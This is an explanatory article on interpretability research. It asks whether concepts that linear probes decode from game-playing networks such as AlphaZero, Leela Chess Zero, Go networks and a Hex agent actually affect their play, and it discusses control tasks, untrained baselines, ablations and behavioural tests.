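# How often concepts that can be decoded from game-playing networks go unused

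## What it means for a network to encode a concept and to use it

A neural network that plays a board game takes in a position as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, called its activation, from the one before. Training improves the network's play without labelling any part of the network with human concepts such as "passed pawn" or "king in check". But interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have found that a very simple classifier can often predict from the activations alone whether such a concept applies to a position.

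The network may carry information about passed pawns without using it to pick a move. Similarly, a tree's rings carry information about its age, though no process in the tree depends on the number of rings. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses this example to distinguish information that is merely present from a state whose content affects what the system does next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. How often this happens is an empirical question, and answering it requires careful definitions of "encode" and "use".

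### The AlphaZero design

Much of the evidence from games concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and networks that share its design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). From a position s, the network computes p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the game's result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Both outputs depend on a shared stack of layers, the torso. In the chess version that DeepMind researchers later examined, the torso has 20 blocks. Each block produces an activation of 16,384 numbers (256 for every square), and each block after the first does so by adding something to a copy of its input. A small policy head turns the last block's activation into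 p, and a small value head turns it into v. A tree search then chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, favouring moves with high probability, high value and few earlier visits. Training pulls p towards the search's choices and v towards the actual result. The network and the search therefore determine the move together, but studies of concepts mostly examine the network.

### Linear probes

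A concept, for these purposes, is any rule that assigns a number to a position: 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if not, or the difference in the number of pawns. A linear probe tries to recover that number from an activation h by a weighted sum,

ŷ = w · h + β,

where w holds one weight per entry of h and β is a constant. For a yes/no concept the sum goes through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. Researchers fit w and β on labelled positions while the network itself stays frozen, then score the probe on positions that it has not seen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under that name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

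McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used positions from 100,000 human games to fit probes for a long list of chess concepts, many of them from the evaluation function of the conventional engine Stockfish. For numerical concepts, they trained the probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They scored the probes by r², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one.

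A linear probe's score measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover the concept on new positions of the same kind, not how much information the layer contains. A network cannot add information about a position that wasn't in the input, so a concept that becomes easier to decode in deeper layers has only become more accessible. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but the lion is much easier for a person to recognize in the photograph.

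Both low and high probe scores can mislead. A low score may mean that the network stores the concept in a curved or scattered form that a weighted sum misses. McGrath and colleagues also point out that a probe may score highly by detecting a confounder, another quantity that is correlated with the concept. Testing on unseen positions doesn't settle which of the two the probe has found, because the confounder generalises too.

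### Two baselines

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can learn much of a task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to label words with their part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that the activations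 encode part of speech, because it learned random tags almost as well.

Games need their own version of this control. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as a fake concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied Hex, a game in which two players each try to build a chain across the board. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and trained a second probe on the scrambled boards, which hold the same information as the originals but none of the patterns that matter in Hex.

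*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a word-by-word control task is pure memorisation, so the task may look nothing like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a control task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may itself help with a random task, in which case control accuracy cannot be attributed to the probe alone.

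The choice of control matters a lot when interpreting a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes on a language model's step-by-step reasoning, because a probe could easily rely on a state's place in the chain. The first gives every state at the same place the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same place, so if a probe does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, place alone cannot explain the difference.

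The second baseline keeps the probe but replaces the network with an untrained one of the same design, with random weights. Probes on untrained networks can do surprisingly well. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, because randomly mixing the pixels happens to spread the digits apart. Hewitt and Liang used both baselines together. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained counterpart, which suggests that training added almost nothing to accuracy. Selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, so the two probes probably reached similar scores in different ways, with the probe on the untrained network relying more on word identity.

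A good control task guards against a probe that memorises, and comparison with an untrained network shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture rather than from training. Neither can show that the network uses the concept. If every connection leaving the layer were cut, nothing in the layer could affect the move, yet the probe's accuracy, its selectivity and its lead over the untrained network would stay the same.

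### A network with two coordinates

A network can encode a concept without using it, even when its activation has only two numbers. Let the activation be h = (a, b), where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the output be y = a.

A probe for b with weights w = (0, 1) is right every time. On labels drawn at random for each input it would score about 50%, so its selectivity is as high as anyone could ask. Now delete b. The usual way to remove a direction w from an activation, which Barez and colleagues set out, is

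h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

With w = (0, 1), this turns (a, b) into (a, 0). It erases b, since no probe can now recover it, but y still equals a on every input. Before either coordinate is deleted, probes for a and b both score 100%, but deleting a sets the output to 0 every time. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show which coordinate the output depends on. This result depends on a and b being independent, because if they were correlated, deleting b could also remove part of a.

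Real networks add two complications, the first of which is redundancy. Suppose the activation holds a twice, as (a, a), and the output is the sign of the sum. Deleting the first copy does not change the output, even though the output depends entirely on a. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not establish that the information was unused. Fitting a new probe after the deletion would find the second copy in this example, but it would miss a copy that reaches the output by a route outside the layer.

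An intervention can also make the opposite error and create an effect that the intact network never produces. Suppose the first example has a third coordinate d that equals 0 on every ordinary input, and the output is a + d. We take an input with b = −1 and patch in the value from an input with b = +1 and the same a, but along a direction halfway between b and d. The activation goes from (a, −1, 0) to (a, 0, 1) and the output rises by 1, even though b has no influence on it. Copying the whole activation would have left the output unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls a direction like b's causally disconnected and one like d's dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from that paper in which patching a direction that mixes the two, in one layer of a language model, reduced the gap between the scores of two candidate answers by 46.7%.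 Patching the entire layer widened the gap by 8%.

### Unused where, for what, and when

A statement that a network does not use a concept is incomplete until it names a layer, an output and a set of inputs.

The layer matters because a network can stop using a concept partway through. McGrath and colleagues found that in well-trained chess networks the probe scores for threats and for the difference in piece count peak at an early block and then drop sharply. They think the network likely uses both as intermediate steps and afterwards discards them or stores them in a nonlinear form. Suppose that is right, and that a readable trace of the threats survives to block 18 because each block copies its input forward. Erasing threats at block 18 might then change nothing, while erasing them at block 5 could make the network play much worse. In that case, the concept would be unused only from block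 18 on.

Whether a network appears to use a concept can depend on which output is measured, because the policy head and the value head use different information. Suppose White is a rook ahead in a quiet position where no available move wins or loses material. The extra rook should matter a great deal to the prediction of who wins, but perhaps very little to the choice between two harmless king moves. Someone who erased the network's encoding of material balance and measured only the move probabilities could conclude that the network doesn't use the concept, even if the value head's prediction became much less accurate.

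Whether a network uses a concept can also depend on the input, as with king safety in chess. An exposed king is a serious problem with queens on the board, but in a bare pawn ending a king in the open is usually well placed. A probe might read the king's exposure equally well in both kinds of position, yet a test set of pawn endings could show no effect from erasing it. Stockfish has this sort of dependence built in by hand, since Silver and colleagues note that its evaluation uses separate material values for the middlegame and the endgame.

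Philosophers have reached a similar view. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, under which a system represents a property only relative to a task for which it uses the information. The paper correctly objects that this makes claims about representation less general. A count of the concepts that can be decoded from a network but go unused has the same problem, because the total can change with the layer, the head and the positions in the test.

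### How large an effect counts as use

Almost any change to an activation in a trained network changes the output at least slightly. If the small example becomes y = a + 0.01b, deleting b moves the output by 0.01. Calling b "used" on that basis would make nearly everything used, so researchers usually compare the effect with that of the same operation along randomly chosen directions. In this example, deleting a random direction moves the output by about 0.57 on average, which is well below the 1 from deleting a and far above the 0.01 from deleting b.

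As a working definition, a concept is used at a given layer, for a given output and on a given set of inputs, if changing or removing it alters the output more than a matched control change does. It is inert if a linear probe can decode it at that layer but it fails this test. A matched control disturbs the activation by about as much as removing the concept does. Deleting a random direction would be too weak a control, because in 16,384 dimensions such a direction usually overlaps very little with the activation. Deleting it does almost nothing, so nearly any concept would pass the test against it. Matching also helps with a worry that McGrath and colleagues raise, that editing activations may push a network so far from its normal states that the later layers produce nonsense. The definition still turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no, so the classification of concepts near the threshold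 will depend on the details of the control.

A concept is not inert if the network uses it but other considerations outweigh it. Suppose a network plays a certain move whenever 3a + b is above zero, where a and b are each either 1 or −1. The sign of the total always matches the sign of a, so deleting b never changes the decision, even though it always shifts the total by 1. In chess, the loss of a knight may count against a sacrifice that leads to mate. Erasing the material balance then makes the sacrifice more probable, but the move stays the same because the sacrifice was already the first choice. Researchers have found computations in real chess networks that later computations override in much the same way. If a test records only the chosen move, the material balance will look inert, even though its effect would show in the move probabilities. Tree search can also hide an effect, since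 it may select the same move even after the policy head's probabilities have changed.

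## Probes and behavioural tests in chess, Go and Hex networks

In the first studies of human concepts in game-playing networks, researchers fitted probes to the activations without altering them. Some also set up positions to see what the network would play. A concept that probes decode well but that seems not to affect the network's play may be unused, though the results of both kinds of test could have other explanations.

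### A sparse probe on AlphaZero

In 2021, McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for just over 200 chess concepts. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, all variants of thirteen basic scores, such as mobility, king safety and threats, calculated for each side and for different stages of the game. The team wrote the other 116, most of which are plainer facts about the position, such as whether a knight forks two more valuable pieces, whether the opponent threatens mate in one, or how many isolated pawns a side has. For yes/no concepts, the team balanced the data so that half the positions were positive examples. Probes usually had 100,000 training positions. A few had less data because their concepts are rare, but none had fewer than 50,363 positions. The score for a yes/no concept is 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

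The probes were sparse, meaning that the fitting procedure favoured weighted sums that ignore most of the activation. For a concept with value c, it minimised

(1/N) Σ (ŷ − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |β|),

where N is the number of training positions and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. With 16,384 numbers per layer, a probe without such a penalty could easily fit accidents of the training positions.

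The penalty can also make a probe miss information that is present. McGrath and colleagues imagine a group of 64 activations, one per square, in which the only active one marks an opposing queen that can be taken. A sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where queens are most often captured, and so miss captures elsewhere. Something similar seems to have happened with material. The probes could read one side's piece count from the raw input, which has a separate plane for each kind of piece, but they could predict the difference between the two sides only after the network was trained. Because the difference is a weighted sum of the input, the limit on the number of weights must explain the early failure. After training, the later layers hold the difference in a form compact enough for a sparse probe to find.

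### Which chess concepts the probes could decode

For many concepts in the AlphaZero study, probes scored low on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training had made these concepts easier to decode. Probes for the random-number control scored zero everywhere.

The probes' most striking success was in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its other scores. After ten blocks, a probe predicted it with r² above 0.75 in every network trained for at least 64,000 of the million steps. The probes also did well at predicting whether a side could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened mate. Stockfish's general score for threats was harder to predict. That score reflects both which threats exist and how much Stockfish thinks each is worth, so AlphaZero may compute the same threats but weigh them differently.

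The number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop was hard to decode at every layer, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Many of the poorly decoded concepts involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty also lowered these scores, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and a probe needs more weights to track them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concepts.

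For many concepts, the score rises quickly over the first blocks and levels off by about the tenth. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later blocks choose moves or compute things outside the list. But the score would level off in the same way whether the later blocks use the concept or only pass it along.

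The team also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest out. In twelve of them, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges, so its scoring function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search doesn't extend exchanges in this way, so it is more useful for its network to take the capture into account. The probe had therefore found an evaluation that agrees with Stockfish's on most positions but differs in the middle of an exchange. An r² of 0.75 is possible even if the network never computes Stockfish's score.

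### Linking chess concepts to the network's output

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They also explain why it is hard to test for causation by changing a concept on the chessboard. Suppose an opposing piece pins a queen to its king and could capture the queen. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so an experimenter who made "the queen can be captured" false would make "the king is in check" true and alter many other concepts too.

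The closest they come to studying use is a second regression, which skips the activations. They computed several concepts directly from the board and asked how well a weighted sum of them could predict the value head's output:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b),

where c is the list of concept values and tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. With only the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as inputs, the weights settled near the piece values found in chess books after 128,000 training steps. With six broader Stockfish scores as inputs, material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Stockfish's imbalance score, which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops, contributed almost nothing.

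The paper describes material as beginning to be "used" at 16,000 steps, but the regression shows only that the network's predictions correlate with material. The side with more material usually wins, so any good predictor of results will show this correlation, however it makes its predictions. The near-zero weight for imbalance doesn't establish that imbalance goes unused either, because the regression also includes material, which overlaps with imbalance, and can detect only influences that add linearly with the rest.

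Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, looked at 100 games from each of three matches between AlphaZero networks at different stages of training. He gave his opinion before seeing the numerical results. In his view, the network at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and lost games because of it, while the one at 32,000 steps judged material soundly. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. The regression weights grew in the same order. But a great deal changes in a network over 16,000 training steps, so training could improve its play and make concepts easier to decode without the play depending on the encoding that the probe reads.

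### The same probes on open chess networks

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so other researchers could not check these results on the same network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on Leela Chess Zero, a project in which volunteers donate computing power to train chess networks by self-play. They chose a family of its networks with almost the same design as AlphaZero's, took 12 checkpoints from training, and fitted sparse probes for eight concepts, including check, a threat of mate, a material advantage, doubled pawns and threats to either queen. They also trained a ninth set of probes on random labels as a sanity check.

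They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The networks came to represent check first and threats to the queens soon afterwards, and the probes decoded concepts about pawns better in earlier layers. The comparison is between the shapes of the curves, because the two projects generated different numbers of games between checkpoints and their checkpoints therefore don't match exactly. The similarity still makes it unlikely that the decodable concepts were a quirk of DeepMind's training runs, but it doesn't show whether the networks use those concepts.

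Hammersborg and Strümke tried to answer that question by restricting the network's input. They trained a second chess network to copy the move probabilities of an existing one, and added a module that hides parts of the board before the copy receives it. For each square and type of piece, the module outputs a probability of letting the information through, and training penalises it for letting through too much. The copy never receives the hidden information, so it cannot use that information directly.

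One of their positions shows that it can be hard to tell whether a network uses a piece of information. In a puzzle with a mate in one, the module gave low importance to the king that was about to be mated. The king stood beside a rook in a very common arrangement, and they suggest that the copy could guess where it was. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. The copy had evidently relied on the king's location without needing to be shown the king.

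The method provides less evidence about the original chess network, because the copy learned to play with pieces missing. According to the paper, the training may also encourage the two parts to obscure information rather than remove it. The module receives the whole board as input, so what it hides could give the copy information about the hidden pieces.

### Words from Go commentary

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture groups of stones by filling the empty points next to them, called liberties. Much of the game's vocabulary is hard to define by rule, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from people's written comments. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players and used the 9,524 played on full-sized boards, which have 458,182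 comments. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. They chose the 30 most common terms and added four board patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls) that a program could detect by rule.

The study probed two Go networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a solid amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The study measured each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe rates a random position whose comment contains a given word higher than a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5. For each word, the study averaged the AUC over ten splits of the data and reported the result for the best layer.

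| Target | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | repeating sequence of captures | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| wall | stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| average of 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |
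| average of four rule-based patterns | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The Go terms were easier to predict than 60 control words such as "the" and "looking" (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). The rule-based patterns were easiest to decode from early layers and the Go terms from later ones, which Tomlin and colleagues take as a sign that the terms correspond to more abstract features.

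The low scores are mostly due to the labels, because reviewers often leave out obvious things and sometimes discuss moves that nobody played. For example, the probe for "atari" scored only 0.69, even though a group is in atari when it has one liberty left and the imitation network receives the number of liberties as input. The probe was predicting whether a reviewer would mention atari rather than whether it was on the board.

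The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 on the imitation network and 0.89 on ELF OpenGo, where only "pincer" among the 30 Go terms scored higher. A Go program is very unlikely to choose its moves based on whether a reviewer will write "opponents". Tomlin and colleagues think the word probably correlates with particular board situations, and the networks may well use those. A probe can therefore score close to 0.9 even if the network doesn't use the target itself, because the target correlates with something else.

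Their study makes no causal claims and offers only a hint of a link between decoding and play. Ladders, which are long capturing races along a diagonal, were by far the hardest of the four patterns to decode. They were harder to decode from the imitation network than from ELF OpenGo, and the study notes that the imitation network often misplayed them. The two networks differ in training, inputs and strength, so this observation is more an anecdote than a test of the link.

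### Nine patterns in Hex

Lovering and colleagues went further in 2022 by testing the same concepts both with probes and in play. Hex suits this well because the rules are simple, pieces never move or leave the board, there are no draws, and conventional programs can play perfectly on small boards. The agent they studied plays on a 9 × 9 board and combines an eight-layer network with a small tree search. Moving first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly at this size. The first player in Hex can always win with perfect play, so the agent's win rate was close to the maximum of 100%.

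They chose nine concepts that appear in guides for new players, each a local arrangement of cells:

- Four are ways to connect pieces in the middle of the board. In the simplest, the bridge, two empty cells each link the same two pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. The larger patterns, called the crescent, trapezoid and span, offer more ways to connect.
- One covers pieces that the opponent cannot cut off from a nearby edge.
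- Two concern ladders, which in Hex are runs of forced moves along an edge. In a bottleneck the defender holds the attacker off, and in an escape a piece already in the ladder's path lets the attacker through.
- The last two mark empty cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever colour occupies it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because that player can answer any intrusion by making the intruding piece useless.

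The paper calls the first seven positive concepts and the last two negative.

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 to train a probe and 500 to test it. To make a board with the concept, they placed its pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattered opposing pieces around it. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were moved to random cells, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. Each concept had a short-term version, in which the pattern was connected to the player's edges so that completing it would win the game, and a long-term version, in which the pattern was useful but not yet decisive. The researchers fitted probes at every layer and reported using 21 checkpoints, although the appendix lists 20 for this agent.

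The control was the probe on scrambled boards described earlier. Selectivity was high for short-term concepts, slightly lower for long-term ones, and lower for dead and captured cells than for the other concepts. Selectivity was also low for ladder patterns, but in their case it was because probes could detect them easily even on scrambled boards, perhaps since ladders occur only along the edges and come in fewer arrangements.

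Short-term concepts were easiest to decode in the last layers and long-term ones in the middle layers. The authors suggest this may be because short-term concepts feed directly into the choice of move, but they left the question of whether the network uses them this way to later work.

### Building a forced position

A behavioural test puts an agent in a situation where a concept matters and checks what it does. The idea came to game research from work on language models, where researchers write sentences that a model can complete correctly only if it handles features such as negation or grammatical agreement. In games, it is hard to find a position where the concept clearly favours one move, because most positions allow several reasonable moves and a strong Hex player may have a good reason to ignore a bridge.

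Lovering and colleagues dealt with this by constructing positions in which a mistake loses at once. For a bridge, they put the pattern at a random place on the board and joined it to Black's two edges, so that the bridge was the only gap in Black's chain. They then extended White's pieces from White's edges up to the gap and added the fewest random pieces needed to make the position legal. White then plays in one of the bridge's two cells. Black wins by answering in the other cell. If Black plays anywhere else, White completes a chain and wins. The team made 100 such boards for each concept.

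By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. Its pass rate began to climb about halfway through training. The full agent, which uses tree search, started passing before the policy head alone did. The policy head's score for the right move began to stand out from those of other moves some time before that move became its first choice, so recording only the chosen move would have made the change appear to happen later than it did.

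The paper also compares when behavioural and probe results began to improve, defined as the first checkpoint with a 5% gain over the baseline. Behaviour improved first, especially for the connecting patterns in the middle of the board, although both levelled off near the end of training. The paper suggests that the search finds the winning reply by trying out moves, and that the network comes to represent the pattern as it learns to match the search.

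### What a pass can mean

Passing a behavioural test may not mean that an agent represents the concept being tested. For part of training, the agent improved at the bridge tests before the probes got any better at detecting bridges. The probes' limitations may explain part of this, since they would miss a concept stored in a nonlinear form. A simpler explanation is that a search can find the saving move without any concept of a bridge. In a forced position the game is nearly over, and looking a few moves ahead is enough to find that every other reply loses.

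The policy head chooses moves without search, so its passes are better evidence about the network. It could still pass without using the concepts. Lovering and colleagues point out that in all their forced positions, the opponent is about to complete a chain. A network that had learned only to find and block such a chain would pass the tests for the bridge, the crescent and the trapezoid without distinguishing between them. They reply that pass rates differed between concepts, which a single blocking rule would not obviously produce, though they admit that the differences were small. They also argue that the agent would still have had to use the pattern as part of blocking the chain. This does not seem to follow, since in a forced bridge position the empty cell that completes Black's chain is also the only cell that stops White's. A network could identify that cell from White's pieces alone.

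A network can have a high probe score and a high pass rate on behavioural tests without using the encoding that the probe detects. For example, a Hex network might encode bridges clearly and play them perfectly, but choose its moves using other information that leads to the same cell.

### What a failure can mean

The result for dead and captured cells looks most like a concept that is encoded but not used. The right behaviour here is to avoid certain cells rather than to find a winning move, so the researchers had the agent play against itself from each test board to the end of the game, and counted a failure if it filled a cell it should have left empty. At the end of training, it still failed 25% of these tests. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) cites the Hex study as an example of an agent that encodes which cells are irrelevant and plays in them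 anyway.

The agent's training suggests a different reading. It minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the game's result, π is the search's distribution over moves, θ stands for the network's weights and c is a small constant. Nothing in this expression rewards a quick win. When every move wins, the agent has no reason to prefer one that achieves something.

An appendix to the Hex paper shows the agent delaying wins. In one position, six moves bring Black closer to victory and a seventh does nothing useful. Most of the available moves have an estimated value above 0.98, and the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 games played from there. In another position, Black can win immediately, yet the search usually favoured a move that wins one turn later. MoHex would have won immediately, but only because its programmers added a rule for this.

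A move into a dead cell may therefore mean that the agent failed to recognise the cell, or that it recognised the cell but had no reason to avoid it. Lovering and colleagues mention both possibilities without deciding between them. The weaker probe scores for the negative concepts are consistent with either explanation, because an agent with no reason to avoid dead cells would also have had little reason to learn a clear representation of them. The 25% is the share of games in which the agent wasted at least one move, not the share of moves it wasted, and a longer game offers more chances to waste one.

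The same problem affects the positive concepts outside forced positions. When the researchers left out White's connections, so that a wrong reply no longer lost the game immediately, the pass rate fell. They attributed the drop to the agent taking a longer route to victory.

A forced version of the dead-cell test would be hard to build. On a board with only one winning move, filling a dead cell would lose the game, but so would any other wrong move. An agent could therefore pass by finding the winning move, without identifying the cell as dead.

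### Why the Hex study cannot settle the matter

In the Hex study, the researchers also fitted probes on one set of boards, tested play on a different set, and compared the average results. They write in their discussion of limitations that "we do not run a counterfactual study". For example, they have not shown that when the network fails to recognise a concept on a particular board, it also fails to use it there.

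That board-by-board comparison would have been informative but not decisive. If the agent misplayed bridges mainly on boards where the probe missed them, that would suggest a link between the encoding and the play. But unusual or crowded boards might be hard for the probe and the agent independently. Separating the two explanations would require altering the encoding of the bridge, leaving the rest of the board's representation as intact as possible, and checking whether the move changed.

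### Changing one stone at a time

Choosing positions more carefully can rule out some of these alternative routes without using the network's activations. Chen and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with LoGos, a language model trained to recommend Go moves and explain them in words. They trained it further on the comments that Tomlin and colleagues had collected, together with rule-based labels and win rates estimated by KataGo, a strong Go engine. They then asked it about pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone.

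In one position of each pair, a certain move puts an opposing group in atari. This forces a reply, so the player keeps the initiative, and KataGo's average win rate for the move is 48.0%. In the other position, the relocated stone gives the group an extra liberty, so the same move threatens nothing and wastes a turn. Its average win rate there is 4.6%. A model that simply associates atari with groups short of liberties will get the first position right and the second wrong.

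Over 1,000 pairs, the model labelled the move an atari in both positions 58.1% of the time and got both right only 14.6% of the time. It was right on 72.7% of the positions with a real atari, the sum of those two figures. Without the paired positions, that score would have looked like a fair grasp of the concept.

The model's choice of moves tended to agree with its labels, even where both were wrong. In the positions without an atari, Chen and colleagues compared the move with a much better alternative. The model put one move's win rate above 50% and the other's below in only 87 of the 1,000 positions. Among those 87, it rated the original move higher in 90.8% of cases where it had wrongly labelled that move an atari, and in 50.0% where it had not.

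The paper tests only whether the atari label is associated with the model overrating the move, so it does not conclude that the label causes the overrating. A group with few liberties nearby might separately raise both the chance of the label and the estimated win rate, in which case correcting the label would not change the model's preference for the move.

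## Networks trained so that the probed property is useless

Most concepts that people have named in chess or Go could help a network play, so a researcher rarely knows in advance that a network has no use for one of them. An experimenter who controls the training data can make sure that a property is useless for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language networks on data in which a grammatical property could not help with the task, then probed the networks for it.

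### Sentence pairs that never change tense

The task was natural language inference, in which a network is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The pairs came from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. To make tense useless, Ravichander and colleagues kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They built two more sets in the same way, one of 102,452 pairs in which every subject is singular and one of 43,178 pairs in which every direct object is singular. A property with the same value in every example cannot help predict the answer.

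The researchers call each of these a control dataset. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, which changes what the probe has to predict, a control dataset changes the data the network is trained on. For each control dataset, they also trained a comparison network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, in which the property varies.

They tried four designs. The simplest adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. The other three are BiLSTMs, which read a sentence word by word in both directions and then combine the resulting states into one sentence vector, for example by averaging them. All four started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned beforehand from how often words appear near each other in a large body of text.

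The researchers then froze each network and trained a probe on sentences in which the property did vary. They used different answer-carrying words, such as main verbs, in the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising verbs would not have helped. These are the probe's accuracies on the averaging BiLSTM, in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

| Property | GloVe vectors, property varies | GloVe vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varies | Random vectors, property constant |
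|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

With GloVe vectors, making tense useless lowered the probing score by 0.14 points. Across all four designs and three properties, the paired networks never differed by more than 2.7 points, and in two of the twelve pairs the network trained on data where the property was constant scored higher. The filtering did not harm performance on the task. On held-out past-tense pairs, the averaging BiLSTM trained only on the past tense answered 65.08% correctly, while its comparison network answered 63.53% correctly.

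The study doesn't establish that tense helps with the ordinary pairs. If tense doesn't help, the close match between the paired networks is unsurprising. But the 82.79% would need explaining whether or not the comparison network uses tense.

### What the pretrained word vectors contribute

Much of the grammatical information came from the pretrained word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues trained the same designs on all of MultiNLI twice, starting once from GloVe vectors and once from random ones, and let training adjust the vectors both times. With random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense for the averaging BiLSTM fell from 82.48% to 61.40%, losing about two-thirds of its lead over guessing. Accuracy on subject number fell from 76.53% to 67.68%, and on object number from 72.29% to 63.87%. The network's accuracy at inference also fell, from 70.05% to 63.33%, so the two versions differ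 in more than grammar.

A high probe score on a pretrained network may therefore reflect its earlier training on another task. AlphaZero started from random weights, so its chess concepts cannot have come from pretraining. But the problem could affect a language model such as LoGos, which learned from general text before it learned Go.

The scores with random vectors are still well above 50%, even for networks trained on constant data. This remainder may come from training on inference, or from the architecture before any training. Ravichander and colleagues cannot tell which, because they did not probe untrained networks. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained copy of a network that builds drug-like molecules scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 on the untrained network and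 0.586 on the trained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the probe scores did not reflect what training had achieved.

### Useless in training, but perhaps not unused

The grammatical experiments do not show, for any one set of inputs, that a property was decodable but unused. Tense never varies in the past-tense pairs, so there is nothing to decode. A probe can decode tense from the mixed sentences, but the network never learned to answer questions about present-tense sentences, and these might strongly affect its later layers. Training would not have corrected this effect, because it never arose during training. Ravichander and colleagues did not change the encoded tense to test for it.

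The filtering was also imperfect, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. The labelling rules agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels 89.37% of the time for tense and slightly less often for the other two properties.

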